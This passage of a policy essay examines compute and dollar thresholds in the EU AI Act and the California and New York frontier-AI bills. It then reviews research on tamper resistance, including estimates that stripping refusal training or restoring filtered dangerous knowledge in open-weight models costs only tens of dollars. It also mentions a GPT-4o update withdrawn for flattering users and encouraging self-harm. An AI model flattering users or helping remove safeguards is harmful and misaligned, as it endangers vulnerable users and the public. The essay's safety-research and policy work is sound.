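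Hooker seems to have been right that a fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date, while Heim and Koessler were right that regulators had nothing better to use before a model was trained. These views are compatible if someone keeps the threshold up to date.

### Raising or lowering the line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The article sets no automatic formula or deadline for these changes.

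Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They thought 10²⁵ would include too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how capable recent models are and how much algorithms have improved. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

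They acknowledged good reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. It could be raised if society becomes better at defending itself against AI misuse, or if regulators can't examine so many models. The right choice depends on whether the aim is to see what is coming next or to cover every model with a certain ability, which they thought policymakers had to decide.

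Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would help only briefly. The computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so it grows tenfold in less than a year and a half. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will be above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027. Both figures exceed the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

Both papers also considered a threshold that moves automatically, set at a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed this threshold through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This would suit a regulator with a small staff, but models with a given capability would stop being covered sooner. If the threshold rises fivefold each year while the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third, a developer could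 match today's best model while staying below the threshold after about ten months. With a fixed threshold, that would take 2.1 years.

To keep covering models with a particular ability, regulators would instead have to lower the threshold. At the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. That is close to the EU's guideline of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that guideline by May 2025. The Commission couldn't examine that many in depth. Many would come from small companies, and a full set of evaluations might cost them more than training the model.

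Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

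In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* summarized an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. That order is convenient but risky, because a higher compute threshold makes the other criteria more important for identifying efficient models that fall below it.

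By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In May, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act, mainly because of problems implementing it, such as missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, describes delays to the rules for high-risk uses of AI but mentions no new compute threshold. Enforcement began in August with the threshold still at 10²⁵.

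As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had changed the threshold. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since lawmakers agreed on the figure in December 2023, they are now about 125 times as large. The threshold would now have to be above 10²⁷ FLOP to keep its position relative to the largest runs, but below 4 × 10²³ FLOP to cover the same abilities.

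## Dollar thresholds in California and New York bills

A FLOP threshold depends on cost only indirectly, but legislators in California and New York also wrote dollar thresholds into bills. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York removed its dollar threshold in 2026.

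### How the price got into SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, test whether it could help cause mass casualties, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

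An early version of SB 1047 had no dollar figure. According to *SB 1047 is weakened* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, it covered any model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and any model expected to be as capable as a 10²⁶ FLOP model would have been in 2024. The second condition fixed a level of ability, so it would have covered more models as algorithms improved. In June Wiener dropped that condition and added the $100 million test. He explained at a town hall that "we're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

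The later text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), based the cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP figures but not the dollar figures.

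Wiener added the $10 million test in August, after critics pointed out that fine-tuning had no dollar minimum. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the test was meant to be permanent, so that smaller fine-tuning projects would never create duties under the bill. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $40 million, so the $10 million test would have mattered only if the agency had greatly lowered the FLOP figure or computing had become much cheaper.

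### What falling prices do to a double test

When a rule sets both a minimum FLOP count and a minimum cost, the threshold that is harder to reach determines what the rule covers. In 2024, the cost of reaching the FLOP threshold was close to the dollar threshold. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips.

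Training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million H100 hours if the chips run at half their peak speed, so the cost reaches the bill's $100 million threshold when an H100 rents for $1.78 an hour. A developer who started such a run at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 would have spent $96 million and had no obligations under the bill. A developer who started the same run in March 2026 would have spent $132 million and had to comply.

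Over a longer period, the trend in computing per dollar matters more than these swings. The table assumes that $100 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, that computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, and that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. The last two columns measure a model's ability by the FLOP needed to reach it in the starting year.

| Years later | Cost of a 10²⁶ run | Smallest run that meets both tests | Ability a developer can reach without meeting a FLOP-only test | Ability a developer can reach without meeting both tests |
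|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $67 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | $45 million | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | $30 million | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.9 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, a new 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $45 million and falls outside the double test, although the model is no less capable. A FLOP-only rule still covers it, but that rule also weakens as algorithms improve. Over three years, algorithms account for a factor of 27 in the last column and cheaper chips for only 3.3. Removing the dollar test therefore corrects only for cheaper chips, which are the smaller of the two effects.

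SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar figures every year with consumer prices. That adjustment is sensible for a fine, but computing was getting cheaper while consumer prices rose. Without the adjustment, inflation would have slightly slowed the rule's weakening.

The dollar test would also have limited how far the state agency could extend the law by lowering the FLOP threshold. At the March 2026 price, $100 million buys 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so lowering the threshold below that would have had no further effect. If prices had then followed the long-run trend, $100 million would have bought 10²⁶ FLOP again after about eight months, and the agency could no longer have extended the law to any smaller training run. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024),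 warned that if a dangerous 10²⁶ FLOP model came to cost less than $100 million, the legislature itself might have to change the dollar figure.

### Did the leak matter?

The change dismayed Mowshowitz, who wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." Still, he hoped it would make little practical difference, since the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. Some commenters on his post thought he had exaggerated the damage. They argued that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the most expensive models, which the bill still covered, and that by the time $100 million was enough to reproduce them, the government would have had time to respond.

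The length of the delay depends on the cost of the first model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to reach a dangerous ability. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, another developer could reach it for $100 million after about 18 months. That might be long enough to pass an emergency law, but SB 1047 took nearly eight months to go from introduction to veto. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the delay.

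Opponents of the bill also noticed this gap and called it unfair. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that a company that trained a model above the threshold would have duties in perpetuity, while a competitor that trained the same model six months later might have none. This could happen because the bill fixed each model's cost at the start of its training. But at the usual rate, costs fall by only about 18% in six months, so it could happen only with models that had cost between $100 million and $122 million. A competitor copying a $200 million run would have to wait about 21 months for chips cheap enough to bring the cost down to $100 million.

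Other opponents expected the bill to cover more and more startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), told Wiener in a letter that the $100 million test was "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. But raising $100 million is different from spending it all on computing for one model. The firm also compared the bill to the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s, which would apply to today's smartphones. This is a fair criticism of a fixed FLOP count but not of a dollar test, because any amount of computing drops out of the rule once it costs less than $100 million, without officials having to raise the threshold.

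### What counts as the cost

The price of a training run can be hard to define, though most people would expect it to be easier to understand than a FLOP count. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at a16z, asked whether the bill's $100 million threshold should include buying data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. He thought small companies would struggle to answer these questions.

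The California bill counted only computing costs, which settled some questions about what to include. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, was more precise. It defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training started, as reasonably assessed by the developer.

Using market prices treats companies that own chips the same as those that rent them. Otherwise the richest developers, which can build their own data centers, could have reported the lowest costs. But there is no single market price. In October 2025, a 10²⁶ run cost $96 million at the contract price, but would have cost about $157 million at the price in SemiAnalysis' composite index, which emphasizes large clouds' advertised prices. New York's wording suggested published prices, and so probably the higher figure. California's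 "average market prices" could have meant either.

The cost of a training run also depends on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. If they run at 40% of peak speed instead of 50%, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $119 million at the October contract price. That developer would have had to comply, while a more efficient one with an equally capable model would not.

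Leaving out failed runs makes the cost simpler to calculate and avoids penalizing experiments, but it makes the test a worse measure of a developer's resources. A company could spend $300 million on experiments and abandoned models, then $90 million on a final run, and remain below New York's threshold. SB 1047 didn't say how to treat failed runs.

### The veto and New York's distillation test

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to using cost and computing to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but dropped the training-cost threshold and imposed lighter duties.

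New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act had the same double test as SB 1047, but a model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

This provision covered less than it seemed to. At the March 2026 price, $5 million buys about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, costs only about $63,000. The text also required the original model to have passed the main two-part test, so a model distilled from a distilled model was exempt.

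The act was further limited because all its duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. An outsider who spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model, but would have had to do this about 17 times to become a large developer through distillation alone. The $5 million test would therefore have applied mainly to the leading companies' own smaller models. The test was still useful, since these companies may sell a distilled model to far more people than use the original.

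### The 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her draft replaced the original text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that legislators won a handful of changes to strengthen her draft. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

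According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the $100 million test and the distillation test. A frontier model is now one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A "large frontier developer" is now one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as in SB 53.

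Hochul's stated reason for the change was that the original would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The industry group Tech:NYC, in *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules. Neither Hochul nor Tech:NYC mentioned the falling price of computing, and New York fixed the flaw in its dollar test mostly as a side effect of copying California.

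| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Distilled model | Covered if it cost over $5 million | No separate test |
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Smaller frontier developer | No duties | Basic transparency and incident reports |
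| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment both widened and narrowed the law. A developer that trains a 10²⁶ model for $45 million would have had no duties under the original act. It now has to publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risks. But only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the law, and from 2028 it can recommend updates in its yearly report.

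### Regulating the company instead of the model

A revenue test is a partial step toward regulating companies instead of models. In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further and applying rules to the few companies developing the most powerful AI, which lawmakers could identify by, for example, their spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses models it hasn't released. Such risks are hard to address by classifying finished models one at a time.

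The California and New York laws already require a large developer's published plan to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the risks of using models inside the company, and who is responsible for carrying out the plan.

This approach also works better as costs fall. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI stays covered even if one of its models was cheap to train, and nobody has to calculate how much computing went into a distilled model. The current state laws don't get the full benefit, though, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A rich company that built an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under either law.

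In the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom was wary of tests based on a company's general size. A company with few employees can build a powerful model, while a much larger one may do nothing risky with AI. The group considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure but thought lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures.

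Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was thought to be doing large training runs without selling anything. New York's original spending test would have covered a developer like that once it had trained a model above both thresholds. Under a revenue test, however, it can spend any amount of its investors' money without becoming a large developer. Even a company whose sales rise sharply in January doesn't face the extra duties until the following January.

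A change in the meaning of "deploy" widens this gap. New York's original act counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment unless the use was for development, testing or legal compliance. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, SB 53 counts only making the model available to others, and the amended New York law follows it closely. A secretive developer with no revenue could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without publishing even the short report, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

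Lawmakers could close much of this gap by covering any frontier developer with either high revenue or high total spending on AI. The total should include failed runs and experiments, because the aim would be to measure the company's resources. But this works only while dangerous abilities are expensive to reach. If the cost of reaching an ability falls from $100 million to about $1.1 million in three years, as in the earlier example, a developer will no longer need high revenue or spending to reach it.

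## The cost of removing safeguards from open-weight models

People can use an open-weight model without high revenue or spending, and any lasting protection against misuse has to be in the weights. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo such a protection by altering the model. Researchers have increased it considerably since 2024, but the computing needed to overcome one of the best published defenses still costs only a few tens of dollars.

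### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns facts and skills, including some that people could misuse, from a huge collection of text. In the second, which is much shorter, developers train it on examples of good behavior, such as declining to help make a weapon. This refusal training changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but removes little of the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which a little further training can undo. Studies from 2023 put the cost of removing refusal training at a few hundred dollars or less.

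"Unlearning" methods try to erase a dangerous subject from the finished model. Their inventors often report that the erasure survives thousands of steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Safeguards can also fail by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

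A developer that keeps its weights private can also screen questions and answers, ban users who misuse the model, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Anyone running a copy can switch off filters that are separate from the model, and the developer can't see what they use it for. As with copy protection, one person can remove a safeguard and share the result. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

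### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build safeguards that would survive further training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then simulates an attack of 64 steps, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would work less well. It repeats this 750 times. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the training minimizes

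4 × (tampering loss after the simulated attack) + (loss on ordinary material before the attack)

The first term is high when the attack succeeds, and the second is high when the model has lost general ability.

The choice of the first term mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction errors. Models trained that way produced enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in dangerous text. That approach eventually held up for all 64 steps.

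TAR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against 28 attacks. Most of the attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000. The biosecurity questions are harmless substitutes for questions that would test dangerous knowledge directly.

| Version of the model | General knowledge before attacks | Biosecurity knowledge before attacks | Biosecurity knowledge after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
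| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

After an attack, a model protected with RMU had 72% of the unprotected model's biosecurity knowledge, and one protected with TAR had 14%, measured by test scores above guessing. By the same measure, TAR removed 29% of the model's general knowledge, a loss few developers would accept in a product. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with TAR, compared with 73% with ordinary refusal training.

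Two of the 28 attacks, which used a cheaper form of fine-tuning, still defeated TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that later work could easily fix this. But a year later, O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

### A common test for defenses

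Defenses were hard to compare because their inventors had each chosen their own attacks and measures. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. They tried 40 variations of each of nine kinds of tampering on every model and recorded the most harmful result. An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

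The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without this rule, the worst results can be misleading, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give little practical help. One model's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best among the special defenses, with a worst score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, against 45% for the undefended one. Eight points of that drop came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

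Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defenses to three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defenses cut the Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

Some defenses worked against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps. After the researchers tuned one called Booster for this attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every tuned defense they tried. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but short trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models are safer.

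### Leaving the knowledge out

TamperBench tested models that could answer dangerous questions but refused to. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge by filtering their training text.

Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers related to biological threats. The strict version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version runs the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

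The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. On the harder of two biothreat tests, the unfiltered model got 36.3% of the questions right and the strictly filtered one got 24.4%, about the same as guessing. Their average scores on general tests were nearly equal, at 56.1% and 55.5%. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the comparison did.

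However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a web search. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a dangerous subject, helped, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied documents together. Filtering seems to work much better for facts than for behavior such as toxic language, which doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

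Later studies have improved on the method, mostly using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, undoing this took 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi tested similar token filtering at 1 billion parameters and found an advantage of only about 1.5 times, so the benefit may depend heavily on the setup.

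Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, one step pushes the model away from predicting medical text correctly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. It lost little general ability.

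### Tamper resistance in dollars

Tokens and steps are convenient for comparing defenses, but an attacker pays in dollars. The usual formula of six operations per parameter and token gives a rough conversion for the filtered model:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

O'Brien and colleagues' training software used about 8.3 operations instead of six because it repeated some calculations to save memory. Their H100s performed 558 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about nine hours, which would cost about $20 at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour.

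The actual tests took about as long. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks used two H200 chips for about 17 hours, or an average of 8.5 chip-hours each. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the most thorough kind of run would cost about $50, at a higher rent of $5 an hour. The model's original training took about 15,600 H100-hours, or $37,000 at the contract price. The further training therefore costs about 1/1,800 as much, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

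Large improvements in tamper resistance can also cost little to overcome. At the same speed and price, overcoming Glarou and Jaggi's 20-fold improvement takes about half a minute and costs two cents. Their models were tiny, and the cost rises with model size. The computing needed grew about 50-fold from their smallest model to their largest, which had nine times as many parameters. If that trend continued up to 100 billion parameters, the cost would be about $65, but this extrapolates to a model a hundred times larger than any they tested.

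Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost directly for models that work with proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then trained the models further on the missing data. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. The cost again rose with model size, and the further training also grew as a share of the original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank in larger language models. It's therefore unclear whether filtering will become a stronger barrier, relative to the original training, as models grow.

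The $20 estimate is a lower bound on the cost of the whole attack because it covers only one run with settings that work, and finding those settings may take many attempts. Forty runs, the number Hossain and colleagues used for each attack, would cost about $800. Each run would cost about ten times as much on a model with ten times as many parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped testing at about 300 million tokens, so the defense might have lasted longer. But they expect that better attacks than theirs exist, so the computing cost could be lower.

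### Data and expertise

The estimate's largest omission is the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless biothreat papers from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, roughly 10,000 times the cost of the computing. They think collecting good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material is probably harder to find than harmless substitutes, and cheaper chips won't make it easier to find.

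But an attacker doesn't always have to collect the data. Someone who has assembled a dataset can share it, and most of the relevant data for protein models is already public. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering isn't enough by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models. Controlling access to the data would add a legal barrier on top of the economic one.

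A long training run takes more computing than a short one but much the same skills, so expertise mainly limits who can fine-tune a model at all. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to do 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to do thousands. A defense that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100 therefore makes the attack longer without excluding many more people.

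Capable AI assistants may reduce that difference. None of these studies measured the effect, but setting up a training run is mostly programming, and Claude has already adapted complicated factoring software to run on graphics chips. AI models also help prepare data. O'Brien and colleagues used one to pick out technical terms and label tens of thousands of documents for their filter. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can refuse to help with an obviously harmful project, but a request to fine-tune a model on a folder of scientific papers may look ordinary.

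Scientific expertise may be a more lasting obstacle. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards still has to judge whether its answers are right and apply them in a laboratory. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, even a model specially trained for biology fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That gap may also shrink as models become more capable, regardless of how hard their safeguards are to remove.

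### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialized data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They used OpenAI's best internal methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

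The hypothetical attacker's budget is about what the original training run would cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.9 million at the March 2026 contract price. OpenAI nevertheless assumed that the attacker lacked the expertise and computing to develop such a model from scratch.

The testers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general performance. On nearly all of OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, an outside organization. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level in biology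 or cybersecurity.

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the altered gpt-oss. The testers hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

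OpenAI had also filtered the training data, but this seems to have made little difference. It had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. A model trained on half of the material on a subject can probably still learn most of it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, deleted every document their strict filter flagged.

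### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Others have since proposed OpenAI's approach for open-weight models more generally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also want developers to test altered versions of their models. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

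Under this proposal, a developer would assess what the model could do without its safeguards, and release the weights only if that was acceptable. Tamper resistance would still help against careless users and people with little time, but the decision to release wouldn't depend on it. This seems right for the most serious dangers, as long as removing a safeguard costs far less than the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

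Even a thorough test measures only what an attacker can do at the time. The weights will still be available in five years, when fine-tuning methods may be better and computing will almost certainly be cheaper. The 1995 panel of cryptographers recommended longer keys to allow for future progress. An open-weight developer could similarly require a model to be well below the danger level on the day of release, although nobody has a reliable rule for how far below.

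Developers who compare a new model only with those already available may find that each release adds very little risk, even if a long series of them adds a lot. Bankston and Soltani's rule for police surveillance has a similar weakness. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with gpt-oss by also testing it against a fixed risk level.

### The case for releasing the weights

Open release has large benefits, and many of them come from the same lack of control that makes safeguards hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues mention wider research and less concentrated power. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, outside researchers could study the safety of a system close to the frontier without asking its developer. Hossain and colleagues also needed direct access to the models' weights for their tests. Companies are more likely to learn that their safeguards are weak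 if outsiders can test them.

Users also benefit because they can adapt an open model to their own work, keep their data on their own computers and avoid paying a provider for every answer. OpenAI expects this to matter especially for health care in places where privacy and cost are serious constraints. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users can also keep a version they like for as long as they want.

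Some defenses could themselves cause harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, warns that data filtering lets whoever trains a model suppress any information they don't want. A developer could filter out accounts of a massacre in much the same way as papers on dangerous viruses. This would be easier to detect if developers disclosed what they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that companies that mention filtering give few details.

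The case for release is strong for models that would be fairly harmless even without safeguards. It is harder to decide whether to release useful models that would fail a worst-case test. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use them before making the weights public. Developers may also be able to separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate that knowledge in a part of the model that developers can delete. It reports that restoring the knowledge after deletion took as many steps of further training as restoring it after strict data filtering. A developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the full one only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, through its own servers.

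## Capabilities kept scarce only by expense

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it, but can't stop another company from building an equally capable one. Much AI policy relies on expense to limit how many companies can do that. At first only a few can afford the newest capabilities, few enough for governments to watch. Like the paper court records in Surden's account, this safeguard comes from the state of technology rather than from legislation, and it weakens as the technology improves.

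### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Heim and Pilz describe a simple model, developed with Nicholas Brown, in which cheaper training affects this kind of scarcity in two ways. The *access effect* is that a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, so the richest developers can build models they couldn't build before.

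If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the combined improvement is a factor of about 4.5. After one year, a developer can match a $100 million model for about $22 million, or spend $100 million again on a model that would have cost about $450 million the year before.

The leaders therefore keep their lead, but no capability stays exclusive to them. By the time a small company can afford one dangerous capability, a large company may have reached a more dangerous one. Heim and Pilz conclude that governments should prepare for older dangers to spread and should oversee the leading developers most closely, because those developers will usually discover new dangers first. The leaders could help by sharing what they learn and by using their better models for defense. But in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that a better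 model doesn't help defenders much. A few dangerous models, such as specialized ones that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts, may never be expensive.

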